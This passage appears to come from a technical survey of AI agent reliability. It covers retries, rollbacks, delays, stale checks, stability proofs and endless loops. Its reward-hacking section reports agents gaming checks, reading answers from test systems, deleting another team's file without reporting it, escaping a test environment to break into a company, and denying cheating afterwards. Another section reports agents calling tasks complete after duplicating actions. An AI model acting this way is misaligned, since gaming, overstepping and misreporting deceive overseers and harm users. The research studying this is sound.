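A tool call can also fail partway through. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) compared failures before, during and after a change to the environment. It first ran each task without a fault, to measure recovery only on tasks the agent could do.

In the main study, two small Llama models completed 83.5% of tasks when no fault occurred. When a change went through but the reply was lost, they recovered in 46.7% of the runs they could otherwise complete. Two newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, recovered in 33% of such runs when the harness sent keys that only a few services accepted, and in 97% when every service accepted them.

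Keys did not help when a fault interrupted a change with several steps. On the four tasks that allowed this test, the recovery rate was 0% both with keys and with plain retries. A key stops a call from running twice, but it doesn't finish or undo a half-completed change. Li found that keys did eliminate duplicates in interrupted batches, but the services in that case could resume a batch where it had stopped.

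Checking the environment before retrying raised recovery from interrupted changes to 26%, but all the successes came from one task. The agent was deploying a new version of a service, found that the new version was already running, and only had to redirect traffic to it. In another task, the interrupted program had left a lock file that blocked further changes. To recover, the agent would have needed a way to detect the file and a permitted way to remove it.

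### Undoing, delaying and rehearsing actions

| Method | How it works | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| Compensating action | Offsets a completed step, such as refunding a charge | A sent email, a cancellation fee, or what others did in the meantime |
| Trial run | Tries the action on a copy or simulation first | The real action, once it has run |
| Held action | Delays an outward action until the other steps are settled | The action, once released |
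| Snapshot and rollback | Restores saved files and the agent's context | Anything outside the snapshot |

Compensating actions come from a database technique called *sagas*. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains that a saga divides a long job into smaller steps, each with an operation that reverses its effects. If a later step fails, the system runs these operations for the steps already completed, usually in reverse order. According to *POLAR* (2026), the SagaLLM system prepares these operations when it builds the workflow, while the STRATUS system records actions as they are executed and has a separate agent undo them.

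*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. If the car booking fails, the agent can get a refund for the flight and cancel the hotel for a fee, but it can't unsend an email. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that undoing a change is also harder when several agents work at once, because one agent's reversal may have to be coordinated with another's changes.

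A trial run can catch some mistakes before an agent acts on the real system. For example, running a delete command on a copy could reveal that it would remove 10,000 files instead of 10. But a copy can't show how a bank or the recipient of an email will respond, and the real system may have changed since someone made the copy.

Atomix holds back irreversible actions until the agent's related steps are complete and no earlier conflicting work remains. In 500 test runs where the system should have cancelled an email, Atomix sent none. A system that relied only on compensating actions sent 400, and one that restored checkpoints sent 200. Two other methods also sent none, but each needed more custom code for the email tool. Atomix's protection depends on labelling actions correctly. With the emails deliberately mislabelled, it sent 300 of them.

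Holding an action also removes feedback. While an email is held, the agent gets a message that it is queued and can't use the recipient's reply to choose its next step. If the agent has two irreversible actions waiting, then after release the first may succeed and the second may fail. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that no software above the tools can rule this out.

When 30% of calls had faults, agents using Atomix completed 57% of 30 customer-service tasks without leaving errors behind. Agents that replayed from checkpoints did about as well, at 53%, while completion rates for six other methods ranged from 0% to 7%. Atomix's clearest advantage over checkpoints is therefore in handling irreversible actions.

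Snapshots work well for files. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent return both its context and its working folder to an earlier point, while keeping a short note about what went wrong. With GPT-5.4, this raised success on 82 long engineering tasks from 62.2% to 87.8%. Starting from 50 states in which an agent had become stuck, agents with rollback finished 30% of the tasks, compared with 8% for agents without it.

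In one task, the agent had to catalogue a set of image files without changing six that were deliberately damaged. It used a wrong setting, and the program overwrote the damaged files with valid ones. An agent without rollback made new damaged files that did not match the originals. The agent with rollback restored the originals, kept its earlier repairs to the software, and reran the program with the right setting.

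A rollback has to restore the files and the context together. When only the context was restored, the success rate fell to 43.9%, well below the rate with no rollback. In control terms, the agent then acts on an estimate of an earlier state in an environment that has since changed.

The same mismatch affects payments, which a rollback of files can't reverse. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) restored an agent to a point just before a bank transfer that had already gone through. The agent no longer had a record of the transfer, so it sent another one with a new request key, and the bank accepted it. This happened in all 10 trials with the rollback and none of the 10 without it. The harness therefore needs to keep its keys and its record of irreversible actions outside the snapshot. Zheng and colleagues propose a system that does this and returns the recorded reply instead of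 running the action again, but have not yet built it.

Few systems offer any of these protections. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found a rollback mechanism in 27 of 435 works.

### Tool calls that start their own loops

A tool call can also start a program with its own feedback loop, like the fast controllers in the three-layer robots. For example, an agent might use a program to keep four web servers running. Small corrections work again inside this loop, and the agent only has to set the reference of four servers.

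Setting a goal is also safer to repeat than ordering a change. If the request "keep four servers running" times out, the agent can send it again without harm, whereas repeating "add a server" may add two. An agent could also state a payment as a goal by asking a service to make sure invoice 17 is paid. This works if the service records which invoices have been paid, so that the invoice number serves as a request key.

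When an agent gives a goal to a lower-level program, the program has to report more than whether it accepted the goal. If the agent requests four servers and the cloud provider runs out of machines, the program may keep trying while only two servers run. An agent that received only "accepted" would wrongly treat the job as done. The program should report the measured result (two servers out of four), whether it is still working or has given up, and any limit it has hit. For a job with several steps, it should also report which steps finished and which have an unknown outcome. Gat asked for something similar in robots, whose controllers could fail but had to detect when they did.

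Common tool protocols have a marker for failed calls, according to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026). But a marker that only distinguishes failure from success can't show whether an action did not happen or may have happened, so the accompanying message has to make that clear. Li recommends that tools also provide a way to look up an action's status, and state how long a request can keep running and how far the records may lag.

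Some software retries failed calls without reporting the retries to the model. Li found that this cut the share of runs in which the action took effect exactly once from 72% to 50%, because the software had already repeated the action by the time the model received a reply. Automatic retries had a similar effect in UndoBench, where Gemini 3.8 Flash duplicated actions in 66% of runs with a lost reply. In Li's tests, where the same model handled the errors itself, it duplicated actions in 14% of runs with lost replies, misleading errors or interrupted batches. The tasks differed, but both results suggest that a lower loop should retry on its own only when repeating the action is harmless.

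A lower layer can also do harm when it provides less protection than the model has been told to expect. Li tested a safety program that told the model it would check before any retry, but the check could not find requests that were still running. Even so, GPT-6 Sol asked the human operator for help less often (3% of runs, down from 12%), and its rate of duplicates rose from 50% to 71%.

The agent is also a lower loop for the person who gave it the task, so it has to report upward. In 90% of the runs in which Li's agents had duplicated an action, they reported that the task was complete, and in 80% they also listed nothing as uncertain. In some of these runs, the agent had no sign of a problem because the network had delivered a request twice and returned an ordinary success message. But an agent that retries without a key after a timeout has enough information to warn the user about a possible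 duplicate.

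## What happens when the world changes while the agent is thinking?

An agent can take from half a second to several minutes to choose a tool call, and most environments keep changing in the meantime. Customers arrive at a website, prices move, and other people edit the same files. The agent may therefore act on an observation that was correct when it arrived but no longer is.

### How delay makes feedback overshoot

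Suppose an agent manages the number of servers behind a website. Let x(t) be the shortage of servers at step t, where a negative number means a surplus. At each step, the agent adds k times the shortage on its dashboard, or removes servers if the dashboard shows a surplus. If the dashboard is d steps out of date, then

x(t+1) = x(t) − k x(t−d).

With an up-to-date dashboard, k = 1 removes the whole shortage in one step. The table shows what happens with the same k and a one-step delay, if the shortage has been 10 for some time.

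| Step | Actual shortage | Shortage on the dashboard | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | Adds 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | Adds 10 |
| 2 | −10 | 0 | Nothing |
| 3 | −10 | −10 | Removes 10 |
| 4 | 0 | −10 | Removes 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Nothing |
| 6 | 10 | 10 | Adds 10 |

By step 1 the agent has fixed the shortage, but the dashboard still shows a shortage of 10 servers, so the agent adds another 10. Step 6 is the same as step 0, so the website keeps swinging between shortage and surplus forever. With a delay of two steps the swings grow, from a surplus of 20 to a shortage of 40 and then a surplus of 70.

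Smaller corrections solve the problem. With k = 0.5 and a delay of one step, the shortage goes from 10 to 5 to 0, overshoots to a surplus of 2.5, and dies away. In general, the shortage settles at zero if and only if

0 < k < 2 cos(dπ / (2d + 1)).

In *On stability regions of the modified midpoint method*, Hrabalová and Tomášek credit this condition to Levin and May. In *The asymptotic stability of xₙ₊₁ − xₙ + Axₙ₋ₖ = 0*, Matsunaga states it for delays including zero. The upper limit on k is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one step, about 0.62 with two steps and about 0.15 with ten, so any proof that such a loop settles has to assume a limit on the delay. If the agent corrects continuously, the correction rate times the delay must stay below π/2, so doubling the delay halves the upper limit on the correction rate.

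This swing starts when the agent makes a second correction before the first one shows up in its readings, for example because new servers take minutes to start or the dashboard refreshes late. Slow thinking alone doesn't cause it, because if an agent reads, thinks, acts and only then reads again, each reading already includes the effect of its last action. The agent can avoid the swing by keeping track of its own actions. At step 1, it could subtract the ten servers it had just added from the shortage on the dashboard and do nothing. This is the prediction step of a Bayes filter. It works for changes the agent caused, but changes with other causes are harder to allow for.

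### Response latency and action age

*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of delay. *Response latency* is the time between an observation and the model's response to it. *Action age* is the time between the observation and the moment the action takes effect, so it also includes any wait after the response. The result of an action depends on the state of the world when the action takes effect.

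In one example, a snake moves one square every 667 milliseconds. The agent observes that a left turn is safe but takes 824 milliseconds to respond. By then the snake has moved down a square, and the turn has to wait for the next move, up to about 1.3 seconds after the observation. The snake turns left from the wrong square and dies when it hits a decoy.

The benchmark RealtimeBench has 180 tasks in six types of game. The model receives a text description of the game and picks from the legal actions. The game keeps running while the model decides, and its previous action stays in force until the new one arrives. Scores measure progress towards a fixed target on a scale from 0 to 100. The team also ran the same tasks with the game paused during each response.

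GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model, took 19 seconds per response on average, while Jev, a model built to choose quickly between given options, took half a second.

| Average score on ten test tasks | GPT-6.1-sol, paused | Jev, paused | GPT-6.1-sol, running | Jev, running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | 48.2 | 29.3 | 6.2 | 21.8 |
| Snake | 42.7 | 39.7 | 0.1 | 15.0 |
| Tetris | 57.1 | 26.7 | 0.0 | 17.7 |
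| Temple (dodging obstacles) | 43.9 | 25.7 | 0.6 | 10.9 |
| River (steering and shooting) | 38.0 | 41.6 | 0.1 | 8.6 |
| Bird (flying through gaps) | 33.2 | 6.9 | 2.0 | 7.1 |

GPT-6.1-sol was ahead in five of the six game types when the games paused while it was thinking, but it averaged 1.51 when they kept running, compared with 13.51 for Jev. Choosing a model by the paused results would therefore have meant choosing the wrong one for games that keep running. In Snake, GPT-6.1-sol's median response took 14 seconds, during which the snake makes 21 moves.

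Jev did no worse in Bird when the game kept running while the model was thinking. Pan and colleagues suggest this is because the agent chooses a whole schedule of flaps, which continues while the model works on its next response. A plan that covers the thinking time can make up for some of the delay, as long as nothing unexpected happens.

Speed alone didn't produce good play either. The fastest of the 13 models responded in a quarter of a second and averaged 7.42, while the best responded in 0.82 seconds and averaged only 16.62. Jev's choices were often poor as well as late. Even with the games paused, which removes the effect of delay, it averaged about 28, compared with 44 for GPT-6.1-sol. Average speed can also be misleading, because a single late jump can end a life. In Mario, MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed had a median response time under 0.9 seconds, but one response in twenty took 13.6 seconds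 or more.

### Using a slow model to teach a fast one

Pan and colleagues then had the slow model, GPT-6.1-sol, teach Jev between games. It studied Jev's failures, tried other actions from saved positions with the game paused or slowed, and drafted written instructions. Jev tried the drafts at full speed, and GPT-6.1-sol revised them. The team adopted new instructions for a type of game only if the instructions raised the score on a separate set of tasks.

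The lessons were simple ones, such as releasing the jump button before jumping again in Mario, or keeping an escape route open in Snake instead of chasing food into a corner. After two rounds, Jev's average on the test tasks rose from 13.51 to 24.19, with gains in all six task types. GPT-6.1-sol did its reasoning in advance, so it added no calls to a slower model during play.

Practice seems to have been essential. After one round, instructions written only from records of Jev's failures left the score at 13.08. Adding practice by the teacher alone gave 14.14, practice by Jev alone gave 13.07, and both together gave 19.35, though the amount of practice differed between versions. The same instructions also raised the averages of three other models. The average for one of these, StartLux 4B, rose from 12.22 to 25.05, but about four-fifths of that gain came from Temple.

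The method needs an environment that the teacher can pause and reset, which rules out most live systems unless somebody builds a copy. The team also tested the lessons only in the types of game that produced them. The nearest equivalent for a web service would be a slow model that rehearses outages on a test server and writes a short runbook for a faster model.

### Running a fast and a slow model together

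Another option is to run both models during the task. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) built three games that advance after the model has generated a fixed number of tokens. If the agent has no action ready, the game uses a default one, such as continuing in the same direction. Counting tokens instead of seconds makes the results independent of the hardware.

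They compared three designs. The reactive agent used DeepSeek V3, which answers without long reasoning, to choose an action at every step. The planning agent used DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, to write a plan, and writing it could take many steps. Their own design, AgileThinker, ran both models at once. The planner kept reasoning, and near the end of each step the reactive model read the latest observation and the planner's reasoning so far, then chose an action.

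| Average score, from 0 to 1 | Reactive | Planning | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy games | 0.89 | – | 0.88 |
| Hard games | 0.15 | – | 0.50 |
| Low time pressure (32,000 tokens per step) | – | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| High time pressure (4,000 tokens per step) | – | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The reactive agent acted in time but fell into traps. The planner's moves avoided traps, but they were based on a position that had changed while it was thinking. AgileThinker did slightly worse than the better of these two agents under easy conditions and much better under hard ones. Results were best when the reactive model had about 5,000 tokens in one game and about 2,000 in the other two.

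AgileThinker kept its advantage in a test run in real time, scoring 0.88, 0.45 and 0.89 in the three games, compared with 0.24, 0.37 and 0.57 for the reactive agent. The games advanced only once every six minutes, so the test supports the design but doesn't show that these models could handle anything that changes quickly. AgileThinker also needs access to the planner's unfinished reasoning, which Wen and colleagues say OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't provide.

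The work is divided much as it was in the three-layer robots, whose controller kept running while the deliberator worked. However, a language model has no guaranteed response time, unlike those controllers. Brooks's robots also had a safer fallback because their lowest level kept avoiding obstacles. The default "continue in the same direction" can steer a snake into a wall. An agent that may be late needs a default action that stays safe for as long as the agent might take to respond.

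### Training a model against the clock

Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, object that designs like AgileThinker fix the balance between thinking and acting in advance. An agent should act at once when a car is coming and think longer when the road is clear. They trained a single small model, Qwen3-4B, to decide for itself how long to think, using versions of Frogger and Snake that kept running while it reasoned.

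The model trained in games that kept running while it reasoned. The harness added each new observation to the context as it arrived, so the model could revise its reasoning partway through. The clock started slow and sped up during training.

The table shows how often each model won a version of Frogger that it had not trained on, in which the frog has to cross the road and come back.

| Games won (%), by tokens between updates | 400 | 200 | 100 | 50 |
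|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in paused games | 49.2 | 8.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Trained to act within a fixed reasoning limit | 97.2 | 27.8 | 27.3 | 24.2 |
| Trained with the new method | 94.6 | 91.8 | 88.3 | 69.3 |

At the fastest setting, the model trained in paused games lost every game because a car hit the frog while the model was thinking. The model with a fixed limit always acted in time but made a fatal move in 76% of games. The new method lost 19% of games by acting too late and 12% by making bad moves.

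Adding observations while the agent was thinking helped most at moderate speeds. On the Snake tasks used in training, it raised the score from 0.56 to 0.94 at 200 tokens per update, but only from 0.55 to 0.60 at 50. At 50 tokens, gradually speeding up the clock helped more, raising the score to 0.85.

In these tests, AgileThinker averaged 18% of the possible reward on unseen tasks, compared with 83% for the new method. The comparison is weak because AgileThinker ran on the model trained in paused games. Its two-speed design might do much better with models trained in games that don't pause. The evidence also covers only one small model in two simple games.

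### When a resource changes between the check and the use

For most tool-using agents, delay causes a problem when something changes after the agent checks it but before the agent acts on what it found. For example, an agent might read that a ticket costs $500, decide that this is within the user's $600 limit, and click "buy" just after the price rises to $700. Security researchers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem. It is an old problem in operating systems, where an attacker can swap a file after a program checks it but before the program opens it.

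Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for such gaps between tool calls. They took 66 AgentDojo tasks that each need at least two tool calls and judged by hand whether a later call relied on something an earlier one had read. They found that it did in 56 tasks. A change between calls could cause harm in those tasks, but the figure doesn't measure how often that happens.

They tried three defences with GPT-4o:

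- Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky sequences cut the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tools found 25% of the vulnerable reference sequences, and only 14% of those the agent planned itself.
- Joining two tools into one, so that the second runs straight after the first, cut the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

With all three in place, the share of runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, a drop of only about three runs out of 66. Joining tools was clearly the most effective, but the model can no longer read the first result before the second call, so it suits pairs where ordinary code can make the decision, such as buying a ticket if the price is at most $600.

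Web pages can also change within a single turn, between the screenshot and the click. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-source browser agents on nine purpose-built pages and five real websites. On some pages, a pop-up or advertisement moved to where the agent was about to click. On others, a price or stock level changed, or a one-time password expired.

All ten agents failed on at least one kind of change, and seven failed in every case. The other three selected buttons by their identity in the page's code instead of their position on the screen, so a pop-up couldn't intercept their clicks. They still failed whenever the button stayed the same but the price beside it changed.

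Adding a warning about page changes to one agent's instructions had no effect, which is unsurprising because the agent had no way to notice a change after its last observation. Jiang and colleagues then had the harness record every relevant change to the page while the model was thinking and check that record just before acting. If anything had changed, the harness cancelled the action and alerted the user. The share of cases in which a change misled the agent fell from 100% to 0%, and the check added less than 0.05 seconds per turn.

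These scores measure only whether the agent avoided acting on an outdated page, not whether it finished the task. An agent that stops whenever a page changes could be almost useless on a site with rotating advertisements, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless updates can trigger the check. Cancelling the action doesn't solve the problem of an expired password either, because the agent still has to be faster next time. A gap of about 0.13 seconds also remains between the check and the click, because browsers have no command that does both in one indivisible step, though this is far shorter than the roughly ten seconds the model spends planning.

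### Locks, version checks and conditions

Databases and many web services have such commands. Suppose an agent reads that an account holds $5,000 and decides to pay a $1,200 invoice from it.

| Method | How it works | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Re-reading | The harness reads the balance again just before paying | The balance can still change in the short gap that remains |
| Version check | The service refuses the payment if the account has changed since the agent read it | It also refuses after harmless changes |
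| Condition check | The service pays only if the balance is still at least $1,200 | Somebody has to state the right condition |
| Lock | Nobody else can change the account until the agent has finished | Everyone else waits while the model thinks |

In a version check, the service gives every item a version number that goes up with each change. The agent's write includes the version number it last read. In a single step, the service compares this with the current number and makes the change only if they match, so the item can't change between the check and the write. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) notes that this mechanism is already widely used, for example in web requests and in Kubernetes, a system for managing servers. The paper argues that the open question for agents is which condition the service should check. If someone else pays $100 out of the account, a version check refuses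 the agent's payment even though the remaining $4,900 is plenty. A condition check allows the payment, but could miss a reason not to pay that nobody included in the condition, such as a new note that the invoice is fraudulent.

A refusal is more useful if it includes what changed. The system in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) applies version checks to files that several agents edit. When it rejects a change, it returns the file's current content, the differences since the agent last read it, and a list of other files the agent relied on that have changed. It then briefly reserves the file for that agent, because two agents could otherwise keep invalidating each other's work.

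Language models are slow, which makes the drawbacks of both locks and version checks worse. According to *CoAgent* (2026), standard locking would make an agent hold its locks for the whole task, blocking every other agent that needs the same items. Standard version checking would make the agent restart the whole task after a conflict. The paper proposes that the agent inspect the conflict, ignore changes that don't affect its plan (such as a new line in a log), and redo only the actions that relied on outdated information. This saves a lot of work, but a correct result then depends on the model's judgement.

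Locks can still be the better choice when many agents compete for the same item. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) recommends them when a wasted model call is worse than a missed chance to collaborate. An agent that can't get the lock gives up before doing the work, whereas a version check detects the conflict only after the work is done.

The same paper describes a gap in methods that check only writes. In 3 of 100 test sessions, one agent wrote a support ticket and then revised it, while a second agent read the first version and passed its decision on to others. The system had nothing to check because the second agent hadn't written anything. Agents that pass on conclusions should say which version they read, so that whoever acts on a conclusion can check whether that version is still current.

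### Events instead of requests

In an ordinary agent loop, the agent gets observations only in reply to tool calls. An agent that checks a server every ten minutes has a 20% chance of catching a fault that lasts two minutes, unless the fault leaves a trace in a log. If a fault persists, the agent detects it an average of five minutes after it starts. Checking more often helps, but every check uses a model call and adds text to the context.

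In an event-driven design, the environment sends the agent a message when something happens. Tonelli (2025) notes in *An Event-Driven Software Architecture for Situated LLM Agents* that loops that only make requests miss spontaneous changes and stop all reasoning while a slow tool runs. In the thesis's framework, tools keep running between calls, publish their current state and send signals. For instance, an agent that starts a pump can suspend that activity and work on something else until the pump signals that it has finished. If a new signal arrives before the agent acts, the harness makes the agent observe again so that it doesn't act on an outdated observation.

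Tonelli demonstrated the framework on a simulated pump system and on two agents taking turns to change a shared counter. These demonstrations show that the design can work, but they don't measure its reliability. An agent must also subscribe to all of a tool's events or to none, so subscribing on a busy system could flood its context.

Gaia2, a benchmark set in a simulated smartphone, uses a simpler arrangement. Its harness collects notifications, filters out the less important ones, and adds the rest to the context before each model call (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, *Gaia2*, 2026). The clock keeps running while the model generates text. In one task, the agent has to message some colleagues and order a cab if nobody replies within three minutes. *ARE* (2025), which describes the platform behind the benchmark, contrasts the running clock with an earlier test in which time moved only when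 the agent acted and new events arrived together each simulated morning.

GPT-5, set to reason at length, had the best overall score in Gaia2 at 42%, but failed the time-sensitive tasks. The models tested are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. Notifications that arrive only between model calls can't interrupt a long chain of reasoning, which is why Schneider and colleagues added observations during the reasoning. Signals can also arrive late or get lost, so the agent should read the current state before taking any serious action.

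### When thinking time is harmless

None of this matters if nothing relevant can change while the agent thinks. A programming agent working in a folder that nobody else edits can think for an hour without any file changing. Schneider and colleagues say the same of coding in general and most computer use, though the results for browser agents suggest that many web pages are an exception.

The risk that an action is out of date depends on the action age and on how often relevant changes happen. If changes occur at random, on average once an hour, an action that is 20 seconds old has about a 0.6% chance of being out of date. If they occur once a minute, the chance is 28%. A risk of 0.6% is acceptable for an edit that the agent can undo, but perhaps not for a large payment, for which a version or condition check adds little work.

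The agent can rely on its last reading of a file in the private folder only while nothing else changes the files there. That reading may no longer be correct if the user fixes a typo in a file, or if the agent starts a second agent or a background program that writes to the same folder.

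## Can the loop be shown to reach its goal?

For many machines, an engineer can prove in advance that the feedback loop will bring the machine to its goal and keep it there. The usual proof defines a distance from the goal and shows that the loop keeps reducing it.

### A distance that keeps falling

A system is *stable* at its goal if it stays close whenever it starts close enough. It is *asymptotically stable* if it also gets closer and closer to the goal. Checking every path the system could take is usually hopeless, but the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov found a way to avoid this in 1892. His method uses a function V that is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. If V shrinks by at least a fixed fraction at every step, wherever the system is, the system must approach the goal.

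The agent from the previous section corrects a fraction k of a server shortage x at each step. With up-to-date readings, the next shortage is (1 − k)x. If V = x², each step multiplies V by (1 − k)², so V shrinks for any k between 0 and 2, however large the initial shortage. With k = 0.5, a shortage of 10 gives V = 100, then 25, then 6.25. If the readings are late, x² can rise for a while even in a loop that settles, so V must also depend on recent values of x.

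Zhang and colleagues, who argue that the harness is the controller, adapt this idea to AI agents. They call a run stable if

E[V(sₜ₊₁) | sₜ] ≤ V(sₜ) at every step t,

where V(s) is the distance between the agent's state s and the states consistent with its goal. In other words, the expected distance never rises.

Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee that the agent reaches its goal. An agent that only rereads the same log meets it, because its distance from the goal never changes. An agent that gambles can meet it too. If 12 tests are failing, for example, a rewrite might have a 50% chance of fixing them all and a 50% chance of permanently leaving 24 failing. The expected number of failing tests is still 12, but half of the runs never reach the goal.

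The condition limits how far a run is likely to stray. If it holds regardless of what happened earlier in the run, the distance has at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching ten times its starting value. But Zhang and colleagues leave the distance to be defined separately for each task. They also define the state as the agent's context and memory, so the distance can be zero even if the server doesn't work.

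### Steady progress

To show that an agent arrives, we need a stronger condition, such as the expected distance falling by at least a fixed amount ε on every turn until the agent reaches the goal. The expected number of turns is then at most the starting distance divided by ε.

Suppose a programming agent starts with 12 failing tests out of 100. On each turn it fixes one test with probability 0.6, breaks one with probability 0.2, and otherwise changes nothing. The expected number of failing tests falls by 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 per turn, so the agent needs 12 / 0.4 = 30 turns on average.

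| Chance of fixing a test | Chance of breaking a test | Expected change per turn | Average turns needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 60 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | About 2,800 |

The agent in the last row meets Zhang and colleagues' definition of stability, but few people would pay for 2,800 turns.

The number of turns varies a lot between runs. About 60% of the first agent's runs finish within 30 turns, and about 95% within 50. A harness that stopped every run after 30 turns would cut off about 40% of them, even though the agent was making steady progress.

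These figures assume that the probabilities stay the same. In practice, the agent will probably fix the easy tests first. If it can't fix the last one, the run never reaches its goal, however fast its early progress. A proof therefore has to show progress from every state the agent could get into, including the unusual ones its own mistakes create.

In theory, a suitable V exists for any agent that reaches its goal in a finite expected number of turns. V can be the expected number of turns remaining, which falls by one per turn on average. But calculating it requires already knowing how the agent behaves in every state, which is what the proof was meant to establish. In practice, V has to be something people can measure, such as the number of failing tests.

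### Who measures the distance?

A thermostat measures how far the room is from the target temperature. An agent with a good set of tests can do something similar. But no instrument measures how confusing a checkout page is, so an agent asked to make one less confusing usually has to judge its own success. In a simple harness, the run ends as soon as the model writes an answer without a tool call.

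Even a fairly reliable judge will often stop a run too early if the agent consults it on every turn. Suppose the first agent in the table can't run the tests and, after each turn that leaves some tests failing, has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it has finished. About three quarters of its runs will then stop too early, because a typical run gives it dozens of chances to make this mistake.

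Suppose the harness also requires a second check with the same error rate before it stops. If the two checks make their mistakes independently, only about 7% of runs stop too early. A second check by the same model on the same context is unlikely to make its mistakes independently of the first.

An external check, such as running the tests or loading the web page, is usually better evidence of success than the agent's own assessment. But the check may cover only part of the goal, and the agent may be able to interfere with it.

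### When an agent games the check

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines *reward hacking* as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. For example, an agent that has to get rid of failing tests can delete them. The number of failing tests falls to zero, so any proof about that number still holds, but the program is as broken as before.

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Cheating included tampering with the scoring and crossing boundaries the agent should have respected. One agent had to free up space in a shared store of software builds. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another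 team was still using and finished without reporting this.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 |

The figures for Claude and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The article also describes a more serious case from July 2026, in which OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

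The differences between the best and worst models are too large to be due to chance. But with only 25 scenarios, the small gaps among the top models may depend on which scenarios Gray Swan chose, and the rates may not carry over to other kinds of work.

Asking the agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates from the institute's cybersecurity tests, which had 475 runs per model, including 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 14.1% for GPT-5.4. When the institute asked the models about it afterwards, most didn't admit doing anything wrong.

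The gap between passing a check and reaching the goal can be large. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an audit of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so more than a third of the passes involved cheating. Some models looked up published solutions, and others read the answers from the test system's files.

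Telling the models not to cheat reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and some models cheated more with an instruction than without one. Cheating also shifted from web searches to probing the test system.

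Rejecting a cheat may not stop it from spreading either, if other agents can see how it was done. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents also copied a cheat labelled as rejected. An error signal in a control loop should push the system away from the error, but here the rejected example also showed other agents how to cheat.

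A developer can make a check harder to game by keeping the tests where the agent can't edit them and holding some back until the end. Efroni suggests planting shortcuts whose use software can detect, because human inspectors and model judges can both miss cheating. These shortcuts can show how often an agent cheats when given the chance, but they won't catch every method it might find.

### Loops that never stop

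An agent that never stops can be as much of a problem as one that stops too early. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched 6,549 Python projects on GitHub for this fault. Their program analyses an agent's source code without running it. It translates code from eight agent frameworks into a common form, works out which operations can lead to which others, and looks for cycles. It flags a cycle that has no effective limit if every round calls a model or tool, or adds to the stored text.

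The program found 340 candidates. A language model narrowed these down to 74, and researchers confirmed 68 of them by hand, in 47 projects.

| Type of endless loop | Number found |
|---|---|
| Retrying after an error | 17 |
| Repeated tool calls | 16 |
| Conversations between agents | 14 |
| Cycles in a workflow | 9 |
| Messages that restart the agent | 7 |
| Repeated runs, delegation or evaluation | 5 |

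All 68 lacked an effective limit. In 26 cases, the loop ended only if the model produced the right kind of output. One example is a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA. If the model returns an empty reply, the code adds the message "Respond with a real output" to the history and calls the model again. If the replies stay empty, the loop never ends, and the history keeps growing.

Retrying does not guarantee that the model will eventually succeed. Whatever caused the first failure is often still in the context on the next attempt, so retries tend to fail together. If each retry had an independent 90% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed 99.9% of the time, but the chance is lower when failures are correlated.

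A limit also has to cover the whole cycle. Limiting an agent to ten turns doesn't help if an outer loop can keep restarting it. Nested limits can allow more model calls than a developer expects, since 20 outer rounds of ten turns each, with up to three attempts per turn, allow up to 600 calls.

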